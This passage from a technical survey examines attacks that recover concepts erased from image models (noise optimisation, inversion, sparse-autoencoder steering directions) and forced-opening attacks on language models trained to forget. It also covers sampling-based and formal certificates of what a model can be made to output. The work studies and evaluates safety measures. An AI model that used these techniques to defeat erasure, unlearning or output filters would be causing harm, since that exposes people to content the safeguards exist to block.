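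*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) uses the same quantity to test models that have been edited to erase a concept. The attacker adds a push to the noise at each sampling step, and the pushes are measured by half the sum of their squared lengths, weighted by step size. In the ideal continuous version, the smallest average total that always brings the concept back is −ln P, where P is the probability that the edited model produces the concept unaided. One unit is about 1.44 bits. If the edited model still produces the concept often, a small push is enough to bring it back.

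Zhu uses the practical estimates only to rank models, though, because they aren't bit counts. For nudity, the test gave 3.9 for UCE, 75.5 for ESD and 224.5 for RECE. Taken literally, 75.5 means that ESD produces nudity with a probability of about 10^−33, but it did so in 9.8% of 1,500 ordinary samples. The ranking was right, since UCE produced nudity most often, at 16.4%, and RECE least often, at 1.4%.

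The source of the harmful content is harder to identify when the attacker's search uses gradients. An attacker who tunes all 16,384 numbers in the noise against a nudity detector doesn't need to supply a picture, but the detector has learned what nudity looks like, and its gradients can transfer some of that knowledge to the noise. The harmful content may therefore come partly from the detector, rather than only from the attacker's own knowledge or the generative model.

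### The adversarial compression ratio

A language model that follows instructions well will repeat any text a user asks it to repeat. If producing a text were enough to show that the model had memorised it, such a model would have memorised everything. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, avoid this by comparing the length of the output with the length of the input. Their adversarial compression ratio for a text y is

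number of tokens in y / number of tokens in the shortest prompt that produces y

The model must produce y exactly under greedy decoding. In the experiments, a training text counts as memorised if the ratio is above 1. A request to repeat a text contains the whole text plus an instruction, so its ratio is always below 1.

They tested the ratio on the Pythia language models, using an optimiser to search for short prompts that make a model output a target text. For Pythia 1.4B, they found prompts shorter than the target for almost half of a set of famous quotations and for some Wikipedia sentences. They found none for random strings of tokens or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained.

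The result for random strings follows from counting. Under greedy decoding, each prompt produces one output, and Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. There are about 50,000 times as many strings of a given length as there are shorter prompts, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1, and the experiment used 100 strings.

The news sentences are a more informative test because English is predictable. If a model gives each correct next token a probability of 1/8 on average, each token adds 3 bits. A 45-token sentence then contains 135 bits of information, and a nine-token prompt can hold about 140. Counting therefore doesn't rule out a nine-token prompt, and so a ratio of 5, for a sentence the model never saw. The searches found no such prompt, but they may have missed short ones. A stricter threshold would be safer for predictable text, and Schwarzschild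 and colleagues suggest using the compression that an ordinary program or another language model achieves.

A model can also reach a high ratio by following a rule. For example, a request to count from 1 to 1,000 is short and its answer is long, but the model need not have memorised the answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues leave such cases aside because they are mainly concerned with creative work. The difference matters less for safety, because an attacker who gets a long set of working instructions from a short request has gained something whether the model remembered them or worked them out.

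We can extend the ratio to images by dividing the size of the finished latent by the size of the input. The table gives this ratio for Stable Diffusion 1.4, at 32 bits per number.

| Input | Bits | Latent's size divided by input's size |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 32 | 16,384 |
| Prompt of ten tokens | 156 | about 3,400 |
| Prompt of 75 tokens | about 1,170 | about 450 |
| Guidance strength at each of 50 steps | 1,600 | about 330 |
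| One freely chosen word vector | 24,576 | 21 |
| Initial noise | 524,288 | 1 |
| Noise at every step of DDPM | about 26 million | 0.02 |

By this measure, controlling the noise is no better than repeating a text back. High ratios can also be misleading, because the random number generator expands the seed. Every latent that comes from a seed has a ratio of 16,384, even if the network is untrained. The ratio is informative only if someone picks the target before looking at the model's outputs. If a short prompt and a seed reproduced a particular photograph chosen in advance, the photograph would almost certainly be stored in the weights.

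### Directions borrowed from the original model

An input too small to contain a picture can also specify what the picture should show. In November 2026, Shi and colleagues tested such inputs on versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which six erasure methods had removed 13 concepts. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set.

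For each concept, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the subject, such as a cat and a dog in the same street. They recorded how the original model's features changed between the two prompts, then selected 30 features whose response had weakened after erasure. They built a direction from the original model's values for these features and added it to the edited model's activations at every sampling step and image position, using the same direction for all prompts and seeds. As a control, they assigned the same values to other features chosen at random.

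The tests included only scenes in which the original model drew the concept and the edited model didn't. Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough such scenes. For some of the concepts and four of the methods, the table gives the share of pictures in which a detector found the concept again.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
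| Cat | 74% | 10% | 76% | 62% |
| Fire hydrant | 69% | 18% | 92% | 56% |
| Nudity | 71% | 48% | 59% | 77% |
| Seurat's style | 94% | 55% | 78% | 91% |
| Monet's style | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pikachu | 9% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
| Spider-Man | 24% | 4% | 55% | 3% |

The random directions never exceeded 8% in these cases. Shi and colleagues count a concept as recovered if the chosen direction beats the random one by at least 20 percentage points. By this rule, they recovered 26 of 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of 39 for styles, characters and logos.

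These rates are probably too high, because the researchers ran every combination twice, with two ways of choosing where to add the direction, and reported the better run. They also used results from the test scenes to make some design choices. When they fixed everything in advance and tried new scenes on a model from which UCE had erased cats, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures with the chosen direction, none with the random direction and 21 with the original model. On FLUX, the chosen direction did barely better than the random one, with the erased concept appearing in 11 of 48 pictures compared with 8.

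Detectors also register fragments of objects. In many of the bicycle pictures, repeated bicycle frames filled the image and the person in the prompt disappeared. Human raters did partly confirm the result for cats. They recognised a cat in 12 of 20 pictures made with the chosen direction and in 2 of 20 made with the random direction.

A model may still contain an erased style even when attacks rarely recover it. A denser direction, the average difference in activations without feature selection, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet or Kirchner in 9 of 14 combinations, though usually without a proper composition. An attack that learned a new word vector from 25 example pictures recovered Van Gogh's style from the ESD-x model every time. But these attacks also supply more information about the style.

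### Three explanations for the same picture

Shi and colleagues leave open whether the edited weights still contain the recovered concepts. They consider three explanations possible. The edit may have only weakened a concept's signal, so that a push makes it effective again. The push may enter the network after the point where the edit acts, so that the unedited layers generate the concept as usual. Or the edited model may build the concept from the information it receives, since the direction and the features both come from the original model.

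Adding the direction for cats to 40 prompts that asked for a dog raised the number of pictures in which the detector found a cat from 2 to 29, and half of the dogs disappeared. The direction therefore carries the instruction to draw a cat, whatever the prompt asks for. In another test, switching off the selected features without adding the original model's values recovered nothing.

The direction consists of at most 3,840 numbers, which are the same for every scene and position, so it can't specify where a cat should sit or which way it should face. The edited network has to determine both. Every method except ESD-u edited only the layers that connect the image to the prompt, so the other layers kept their original weights and can probably still generate a cat. With ESD-u, the direction recovered cats and fire hydrants much less often, which fits the explanation that the unedited layers supply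 the content, but it still recovered bicycles every time.

The matched random directions don't distinguish between the explanations. They show that the content of the push matters, which would be true whether the push reactivated a concept stored in the model or described one the model lacked.

### A model that has seen only dogs

The most direct control for inversion is a model that never learned the concept. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran this control in *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, although they were studying how to generate new kinds of images, not how to test erasure. They used a diffusion model trained only on photographs of dogs' faces to invert pictures of human faces, churches, bedrooms and galaxies. The frozen model accurately reproduced pictures of all these subjects when it started from the resulting noise, but drew dogs when it started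 from ordinary random noise.

This undermines a common reading of the inversion results for erased models. Rusanovsky and colleagues count a model as remembering an image if it can generate it, whether or not the image was in its training data, and conclude that information about erased concepts persists in the model. By that standard, the dog model would also count as remembering galaxies. The near-perfect copies of nude pictures, which were equally good before and after erasure, may show only that the sampler can reproduce a picture already encoded in the starting noise.

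The comparison isn't exact, because the dog model works directly on pixels and has no prompt, whereas the erased models work on latents and received a caption. A caption could bring in some of the model's own knowledge, but it can't explain the results of Weng and colleagues, who recovered erased objects from inverted noise most often when the prompt was empty. Someone would still have to repeat the dog experiment with a text-to-image model to settle the question.

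Zhu and colleagues also generated new pictures of the unfamiliar subjects by choosing noise close to what they had recovered from examples. So even a picture that matches none of the attacker's examples doesn't prove that the weights contained the subject. Some attempts failed, and the model drew dogs again.

They also found that a human face gradually turned into something like a dog as they raised eta from 0 to 1, which made the sampler add more fresh noise at each step. Fresh noise overwrites what the attacker encoded in the initial noise, so the output depends more on what the model learned in training. This suggests an easy test, which is to sample at a high eta and check whether an erased concept still appears. If it does, it more likely came from the weights, though a rough outline from the attacker's noise might also survive.

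### Training with and without the concept

A more thorough control trains the same kind of model many times, with and without the material in question. Earlier work on language models calls the difference counterfactual memorisation:

average score of models trained with y − average score of models trained without y

Here y is a text, and the score measures how well a model reproduces it. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider this impractical for large language models because of the cost of retraining. It is more practical for modest image models, since Friedrich and colleagues have already trained versions of one on several datasets with different shares of unsafe images. Running the same inversion on their models with and without unsafe training images would show how much of the recovered content depends on training on such images.

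Their results also show why it may be hard to attribute harmful content to either the model or the attacker. Even the model trained without unsafe images produced some unsafe pictures that the attacker hadn't supplied.

The sparse-autoencoder test needs a different control, because two models trained separately arrange their activations differently. A direction from one would probably not represent the same thing in the other, so a failed transfer would prove little. Researchers could instead train a copy of a model on an invented object, take a direction from the copy and add it to the untouched original. If the original then drew the invented object, the direction must have supplied it. If it drew nothing recognisable, recovering a real erased concept this way would be better evidence that the edited weights still hold some of that concept.

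### A known opening and an unknown answer

An attacker who fixes the opening of a language model's reply, for example as "Sure, the answer is", uses a little knowledge to obtain much more. Jiang and Haghtalab write such an output as y = ab, where the attacker knows a in advance and wants to learn b. The forced opening contains no information about the answer, so a correct answer must come from the model unless it was easy to guess.

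Schwarzschild and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Their attack pushed the model towards agreeing to answer and used no information about the true answers. It got 57% of the correct answers from the original model and 50% from the version trained to forget. This is much stronger evidence of retained knowledge than success with an attack that optimises the prompt towards the known answer. Jiang and Haghtalab leave open how much of an output an attacker generally has to know before the model can supply the rest.

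The attacker may still contribute by checking the answers. If a model gives 1,000 sets of instructions and only one works, identifying it takes about 10 bits of information, which the attacker has to get from expertise or from testing them. An attacker who lacks the expertise and can't test them has gained less than the model's output suggests.

### When the attacker already knows the output

The argument from the identity function does not extend to robots. An attacker may already know which path would fly a drone into a building and learn nothing from the controller, but making the drone follow that path still causes harm. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore consider surjectivity a more serious risk in robotics than in text. Even the identity function would be dangerous if it passed a stranger's input straight to the motors. The same is true of text that another program executes, such as an instruction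 to transfer money. In these cases the attacker needs control over what the output does, and counting bits does not measure the danger.

When harmful content depicts a real person, the attacker and the model can each supply part of it. Suppose someone gives an image model a photograph of a neighbour and asks for a nude picture. The neighbour probably wasn't in the model's training data, and the photograph doesn't show their body. The attacker supplies the face, the model supplies the body and lighting, and the combination harms the neighbour.

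Erasing the neighbour's name from the model wouldn't help, because the photograph supplies the likeness. Erasing nudity might help, because the attacker doesn't already have that part. But the attacker could supply it too, by pasting the neighbour's face onto a nude photograph of someone else and having the model blend the two. The model would then contribute little of the content, but it could still make the forgery quicker to produce and harder to recognise.

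## Measuring a reachable set and certifying that an output lies outside it

A developer usually wants to show that nobody can obtain harmful content from a model, not trace where the content came from after someone has. Running the model many times takes little compute and works on any model, but it can miss outputs that only rare inputs produce. A mathematical proof would cover those outputs too, but for diffusion models, researchers have managed such proofs only on tiny ones.

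### Estimating a reachable set from samples

Cheng and colleagues treat the model as a closed box. The tester chooses a readout that sorts outputs into N classes and a probability distribution over inputs. The tester then draws m inputs, runs the model on each and lists the classes that appear. With a confidence of at least 1 − δ, the list contains every class whose probability is at least p, provided that

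m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

Here p is the smallest probability the tester wants to cover, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing a class at least that likely.

The proof uses a union bound. A class with probability at least p fails to appear in m independent runs with probability at most (1 − p)^m. The probability that at least one of N such classes fails to appear is therefore at most N · (1 − p)^m, and the value of m given by the formula makes this at most δ.

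With 20 classes, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, 597 runs are enough. If p is one in a million, the tester needs about 6 million runs. The number of classes matters much less, since having 2,000 classes would raise the 6 million only to 10.6 million. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the model.

Cheng and colleagues checked the bound on Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 replies to approximate the true distribution of formality scores. For ten classes and p = 0.05, the formula requires 104 runs. Over 200 repetitions, 104 runs gave the stated confidence, but about 40 would have been enough.

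A worked example in the paper's appendix gives 2,204 runs for eight classes, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, but the formula gives 5,073. The error apparently comes from mixing base-10 and natural logarithms. With 2,204 runs, the formula guarantees only that the chance of missing a class is below 88%, rather than below 5%.

### Adding more starting contexts

To estimate what a model can reach from most starting contexts, the tester repeats the procedure from k randomly drawn contexts and keeps only the classes that appear for all of them. The matching bound is

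k ≥ log(ε · δ_C) / log(1 − α)

α is the share of contexts from which an output may be unreachable, ε is the most the estimate may wrongly include, and δ_C is the acceptable chance of exceeding ε. With α = 0.1 and the other two at 0.05, k is 57. An output reachable from fewer than 90% of contexts would appear for all 57 contexts less than 0.25% of the time. For the formality experiments, which use ten classes and an overall confidence of 95%, the two bounds together require about 60 contexts with 200 conversations each, or about 12,000 in total.

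The estimate can leave out an output that belongs in the α-controllable set, although Cheng and colleagues state that it never does. When α is 0.1, an output reachable from 95% of contexts belongs in the set, but it would appear for all 57 contexts only about 5% of the time. So an output may be missing from the estimate only because it failed to appear for a single context.

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a looser rule, which keeps an output if it appears for at least a fraction 1 − α of the sampled contexts. They use the same formula for k, although that formula assumes the stricter rule. With 57 sampled contexts, an output reachable from only 85% of contexts would pass the looser rule about one time in eight.

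### How well ordinary requests work

In the language model experiments, another model, Mistral-7B, wrote the conversation openings used as starting contexts. The table shows how much of each requested range was in the estimated controllable set after five turns, when the first request included five examples.

| Requested property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, 0 to 1 | incomplete | 100% | 100% |
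| Average word length, 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| String length, 1 to 10 characters | below 80% | below 80% | 80% |
| Even or odd number | incomplete | 100% | incomplete |

No model did well on everything. Qwen3-4B covered the whole range of formality but almost none of the range of word lengths, where it often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number when asked for an even or odd one, but it failed the test because its success depended on how the conversation had begun.

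The form of the request mattered as much as the model. Without examples, the controllable set of Gemma3-4B covered barely half of the formality scale. Examples may help partly because the model copies them. In the three Qwen3-4B conversations that Cheng and colleagues examined, the model mostly took the example closest to the requested score and changed a few words. Larger models did better, but with no examples and only one turn, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights still missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores.

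Image models were no easier to control. When prompts asked for a specific number of objects, from 0 to 20, the best model, a fast version of FLUX, was typically off by 3.5. Two models produced pictures across the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between the requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Poor control of this kind offers little protection, because an attacker who can make enough attempts can generate pictures until one has the saturation they want.

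### Outputs that sampling leaves out

The guarantee covers only classes that the tester's own inputs produce with probability at least p. Cheng and colleagues discard rarer classes as negligible. With p = 0.01, a test could miss a harmful class that appears in 0.9% of runs, and the guarantee would still hold.

Random testing can miss harmful outputs that an attacker would find, because attackers choose their inputs to produce harm. Suppose exactly one ten-token prompt makes Falcon-7B produce a particular harmful text. A tester who draws ten-token prompts at random would need more than 10^48 runs to be confident of finding it. An attacker can use a search algorithm that improves a prompt step by step, and once one person has found the prompt, anyone can reuse it.

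A simple inequality bounds how much the guarantee weakens when the inputs change. If no input is more than c times as likely under the attacker's distribution as under the tester's, a class of outputs with probability below p in the test has probability below c · p in the attack. For c = 100, a limit of one in a million becomes one in 10,000, which is still useful. If the attacker sends the one harmful prompt every time, c is about 10^48, so the limit exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not transfer to a different input distribution.

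Amo Alonso and Pavone overlook this limit when they retell the formality experiment. They call the part of the scale that Gemma3-4B didn't cover without examples "provably-not-reachable", and write that no admissible sequence of inputs can lead there. Yet the same model, with the same weights, reached those scores when the first request included five examples. The experiment shows only that one request template, followed by automatic corrections, didn't reliably reach them from all the sampled contexts.

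Sampling can prove that an output is unreachable when the admissible set is small enough to test completely. Suppose a service offers 50 fixed prompts and 1,000 seeds, with a deterministic sampler and no other settings. It can produce at most 50,000 pictures, and generating them all at 3 to 5 seconds each takes two to three days on one graphics card. If none is harmful, no user restricted to those inputs can obtain a harmful picture. For a single prompt, a search can give the same assurance about replies above its threshold if it checks all of them, as some runs of the jailbreak oracle do, but the assurance doesn't extend to replies below the threshold.

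### Proving something about every input

When there are too many inputs to list, a proof has to cover a whole region of them at once, as neural network verification does. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) explains that ordinary testing tries a finite number of inputs, while verification checks whether any input in a region could push the output outside safe limits.

The simplest method replaces each number in the network with an interval that must contain it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example that shows its weakness. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let a layer compute

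y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂

Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4. But y₁ + y₂ equals 2x₁, which always lies between −2 and 2. The computed range is too wide because interval arithmetic doesn't account for y₁ and y₂ depending on the same inputs.

Better methods keep track of this dependence. CROWN bounds each output by linear functions of the original inputs. Another method uses zonotopes, shapes in which each coordinate is a centre value plus fixed multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Both give the exact range in the example. They have to approximate nonlinear layers, however, and the errors can build up from layer to layer.

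These methods are sound, meaning they never confirm a false claim, but they can fail to confirm a true one. The calculated range may include a harmful output that the network cannot produce, so the verifier can split the region into smaller pieces and try again. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially, and the underlying problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

Deep networks are particularly hard to bound. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with plain intervals. This changed the final bounds by up to 6 units in a small image classifier with four layers, and by up to 792 in one with six. They also computed bounds for a network with more than a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer. An image generator has many layers and runs all of them at every sampling step.

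Recent work has made the proofs more trustworthy. *TorchLean* (2026) states interval and linear bounds as theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. TorchLean runs and verifies the same definition of the network, so the proof can't be about a slightly different one. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) turns zonotope calculations into formal proofs that a controller is safe. Neither makes the bounds tight enough for a large image model.

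### Proofs about generative models

In *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, Giacomarra, Paoletti and colleagues (2025) applied verification directly to a diffusion model. Their models generate paths for a vehicle or robot, and each path must meet a requirement, such as never touching a wall. They choose a promising noise tensor, place a small box around it and use CROWN to prove that every noise in the box gives a path that meets the requirement. They enlarge the box as long as the proof succeeds, then restrict the sampler to noise from boxes that have passed.

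Within those boxes, the models met their requirements every time. The verification also covered GANs (generative adversarial networks), which turn noise into an output in a single pass. Without the restriction to those boxes, the GANs produced acceptable paths in only 8% to 47% of samples, depending on the task.

The diffusion models were tiny: they drew paths of at most 17 points in a plane, so the noise had about 34 numbers, and they used six deterministic steps. Even so, one check took about 120 minutes, compared with 2 minutes for a GAN. Plain intervals were too loose to be useful. The method handled a three-dimensional task with a GAN but not with a diffusion model. Giacomarra and colleagues report that verification time grows exponentially with the complexity of the model and the size of its noise. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has about 480 times as many noise numbers as these models and commonly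 uses 50 steps.

A proof about a small box also covers very little of the noise distribution. The boxes started with a width of 0.02 in each dimension. In 34 dimensions, such a box contains less than one part in 10^71 of the probability of Gaussian noise. A service that draws its own noise can avoid this problem by staying inside the boxes, but an attacker who can set the noise can choose a value outside them.

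Letting the attacker choose the noise also makes the bounds looser. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) verified controllers that steer using camera images, and it replaced the camera with a small image generator. When that generator was a GAN with only two free noise inputs, each between −0.08 and 0.08, the computed pixel ranges were much wider than anything the camera would produce. The paper fixed this by using a generator without free noise, but a proof that must cover every noise an attacker might choose can't remove the noise.

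For some models, no method can certify that an output is unreachable without limiting the initial noise. Where the surjectivity theorem of Jiang and Haghtalab applies, every latent has an initial noise that produces it, so the claim that no noise leads to a harmful picture is false. A proof has to cover a smaller set of initial noises, such as those of ordinary length, and use details of the trained weights to show that nothing in that set leads to a harmful picture.

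Certification also needs a mathematical definition of harm. A requirement to stay away from a wall can be written as a simple inequality, but nobody has a comparable formula for nudity. The verifier would have to attach a nudity detector to the image model and prove that the detector's score stays low. The proof would apply only to that score, and the detector can make mistakes.

### Working backwards from a harmful output

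A proof can also work backward from the harmful outputs to the earlier states that could lead to them. This covers every possible attack without trying any of them. In the three-token toy model with greedy decoding, which always writes A, suppose an attacker wants CCC and may replace two tokens. Before the last token, the attacker must already have CC and at least one replacement left. Before the second token, they must have C and at least two left. They would therefore need three at the start, so CCC is unreachable with two.

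Hamilton-Jacobi reachability extends this reasoning to continuous systems such as robots. As *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) explains, an expert first defines a failure set. Let ℓ(s) be a score that is negative when state s is in this set, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows after action a. The value of a state is then

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

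If V(s) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. The formula takes the maximum because the robot is trying to avoid failure. For an attacker who is trying to cause it, the maximum becomes a minimum:

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), min over u of V(f(s, u)) }

A negative value means that some sequence of control inputs leads to failure. If the starting state's value isn't negative, the harmful outputs are unreachable.

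V is hard to compute. The latent of Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 numbers, so a table with only ten values for each would need 10^16,384 entries. For large systems, researchers therefore train a neural network to approximate V, often by reinforcement learning, as *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes. Feng, Sahin and Thorup (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. They also trained a safety filter for racing cars that takes more than 16,000 numbers as input, and it worked on a physical model car. But a learned V is an estimate that can be wrong in places nobody has tested, and an attacker would look for those places.

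*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025) applies backward reachability to the internal states of language models. A classifier trained on safety data supplies the score ℓ, so the method's warnings are not proofs. Its formula defines dangerous prompts as those that lead to harm under every control input. This definition suits a developer steering the model away from harm, but a prompt outside the set could still lead to harm if an attacker chose the control inputs.

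Because text is generated in discrete steps, it can also be analyzed another way. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats generation as a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states with known probabilities, and checks properties of the text over several steps. For one prompt and a strict cut-off, a complete check is possible if the reply is short. If the sampler keeps five tokens at each step, there are about 10 million possible replies of ten tokens, but about 10^35 of 50 tokens.

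### Certificates as a policy instrument

Amo Alonso and Pavone propose that regulators use such guarantees. They argue that developers can overfit or game a benchmark, which measures typical behaviour on a fixed set of tests. A certificate would instead establish, at a given level of confidence, what a model can and cannot be made to do. They suggest extending these guarantees to whole systems and requiring them before deployment, which they think regulators could do before harder problems are solved.

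Their case depends partly on the claim that a certificate of this kind holds regardless of the prompt distribution. The formula for m in the sampling bounds works for any distribution the tester chooses, but the result applies only to that distribution. The GenCtrl paper, which Amo Alonso also co-wrote, lists this among its limitations. A developer could game such a certificate by choosing mild prompts, much as they could with a benchmark.

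A certificate based on sampling could still be useful against accidental harmful outputs. Suppose a regulator wants to know that ordinary use of an image service produces harmful pictures less than once in a million requests. If the tester samples from real requests and looks for a single class of harmful picture, finding none in about 3 million pictures would establish this with 95% confidence. Generating the pictures would take three and a half to six months on one graphics card, or about a day on 150. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless picture in 1,000 would flag about 3,000 of them for people to check.

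The certificate would need to contain at least the following:

| Entry | Example | Change that would make it invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | checksum of the model file | further training or concept erasure |
| Sampler | DDIM, 50 steps, guidance strength 7.5 | users can set the guidance or schedule |
| Admissible inputs | prompts of up to 75 tokens | users can submit noise or unfinished latents |
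| Source of test inputs | random sample of last month's requests | a new group of users, or an attacker |
| Definition of harm | named detector, with human review | a broader definition |
| Result | none harmful in 3 million, at 95% confidence | earlier failed attempts that the developer left out |

The last entry matters because a model with a harmful rate of exactly one in a million would pass this test 5% of the time. A developer who ran the test 14 times on that model and reported only the best result would have about an even chance of passing. An outside body could prevent such selective reporting by registering each test before it begins.

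A regulator would also have to treat sampled and proved certificates differently. A proof also covers attackers who control fewer inputs, by the inclusion rule, but a sampled certificate may not. Suppose one request in 10,000 concerns a particular subject, and 1% of the pictures produced for that subject are harmful. The overall rate of harmful pictures could be as low as one in a million, yet a user who asked only about that subject would need about 100 pictures on average to get a harmful one.

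## Whether safety can be assured by the weights alone

A certificate has to name the sampler and the admissible inputs as well as the weights. A sceptic might go further and say that no training can make the weights themselves safe:

1. With enough control over sampling, an attacker can make a model produce any output.
2. Weights are safe only if no attacker can make them produce a harmful output.
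3. So no weights are safe.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But what the argument proves depends on how much control is enough, which the first premise leaves open, and on what attackers control, which the second doesn't limit.

### Whether every output is reachable

An attacker who picks every token or overwrites the last latent can produce any output, even from a model with random weights. If "enough control" means this, the first premise is true but gives no information about any model. The surjectivity theorem supports a more interesting version of the premise, in which the attacker sets only the initial noise or the input vectors. This version holds for a deterministic image sampler with bounded predictions, but it doesn't cover samplers that clip their estimates or a chatbot whose users can send only text.

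Training that flattens a network's response in the directions that lead to harm may not eliminate that response. Jiang and Haghtalab discuss a related objection, that ordinary training already pushes networks towards low-rank matrices, which can't produce outputs in some directions. They reply that in practice such matrices are only approximately low-rank. A layer that multiplies one direction by 0.001 can still produce every value in that direction if its input is 1,000 times as long. A service that checks the length of its inputs might detect this, but someone running their own copy wouldn't face that check.

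A weaker form of the premise requires only repeated sampling. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) treat safety training as a reweighting of what the base model would have said:

new probability of y = old probability of y · weight of y / total

Training can be modeled as multiplying the probability of each output by a factor, then dividing by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. If every factor is above zero, every output the base model could produce remains possible. For example, if a base model answers some request harmfully 10% of the time, and training gives those answers a factor of 1/10,000 and all others a factor of 1, the harmful answers still appear about once in 90,000 replies.

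Dutt and colleagues correctly conclude that reweighting alone can't delete harmful outputs. But softmax gives every text a positive probability, even in a model trained on nothing about the subject, so a positive probability doesn't distinguish a model that has learned harmful information from one that could produce it only by chance.

### What should count as safe weights

Under the second premise's standard, an untrained network and a program that returns its input unchanged are both unsafe. Nothing can meet this standard, so it doesn't help a developer choose between two sets of weights. The table compares it with three alternatives.

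| Weights are safe if … | What becomes of the sceptic's conclusion | What the weights affect |
|---|---|---|
| no control of any kind leads to harm | true of all weights, trained or not | nothing |
| no input in a given admissible set leads to harm | true for some sets, false for others | which outputs those inputs reach |
| no attack within a given budget finds harm | doesn't follow, because the theorem gives no search cost | the cost of the search |
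| the model adds little to what the attacker supplies | doesn't follow, because copying adds nothing | what the model can add |

With an admissible set, safety depends on both the weights and the sampler. An image service that allows only a fixed list of prompts and seeds could be safe in this sense, but the same weights could be unsafe if users can submit their own noise.

When the attacker can search only a limited amount, safety is a matter of degree. For example, noise-targeted training made nude pictures several times harder to find, and the theorem doesn't rule out improvements of this kind.

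The model's own contribution can also be put in terms of cost. Let c₀ be the cheapest way to obtain a harmful output without the model, and c₁ the cheapest way with it. The contribution is then

c₀ / c₁

An attacker must already have a picture to invert it, so this route takes more effort than c₀ and adds nothing. If a one-line request replaces a month of expert work, the ratio may be in the thousands. This seems the right standard for dangerous knowledge. It works less well for robots and forged photographs, which can do harm even if the attacker learns nothing.

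### The case for acting at run time

Jiang and Haghtalab divide practical safety work into training a model to behave safely and filtering its outputs. They say providers like training because it adds no delay and doesn't discard finished outputs. They take surjectivity as further evidence that training is "not a sufficient line of defense on its own". Their strongest point is that the theorem would still apply to a model trained with a better method.

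However, the theorem is a weak argument for filters. An attacker who can set noise tensors or input vectors usually runs the model themselves, so they can switch the filter off. A service that controls its own filter rarely accepts such inputs. For that service, a better reason to add a filter is that ordinary prompts and repeated sampling already produce harmful outputs.

Amo Alonso and Pavone give a different argument, which applies even without an attacker. Whether an output is acceptable often depends on the user, the task and the surroundings. For example, a robot arm movement that is harmless in an empty room can be dangerous when someone is standing there. No training run can cover every situation in advance. They conclude that adjusting the weights isn't enough to certify behaviour that depends on context, and that a model needs a controller that measures and corrects its behaviour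 as it runs.

Amo Alonso and Pavone compare this with the engineering of jet engines and chemical plants. Engineers measured a few important quantities in these systems and corrected them through feedback, without ever describing the systems completely. Amo Alonso and Pavone don't want to replace training, which they regard as slower feedback that acts on the weights.

With its weights fixed, a network can still respond to context in its input, but it is difficult to prove beforehand that the response will be right. A run-time controller has a similar difficulty, because it can correct only what it measures, and engineers choose those measurements in advance. An attacker, unlike a jet engine, also looks for quantities that the sensors miss. The comparison with jet engines is therefore most convincing for accidents, and for attackers who can't switch the controller off.

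### Knowledge the model never learned

Other researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights from the start, because they think a sampler can't extract facts the network never learned. The surjectivity theorem doesn't contradict this. GPT-2 produced sentences from 2025 newspapers only because someone put them into its input.

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They first removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of some models. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and one version of the filter then used a classifier to select which of these to keep in the last phase of training. The stricter version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main collection. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing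 used for training.

The test used questions about harmless facts as a stand-in for dangerous ones. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues also gave attackers control of the network's activations, which is similar to the sampling attacks in this report. They optimised a single disturbance to make a model answer a set of questions correctly. The attack worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the models couldn't compare the answers. They suspect that the disturbance made the models better at guessing rather than at recalling biology.

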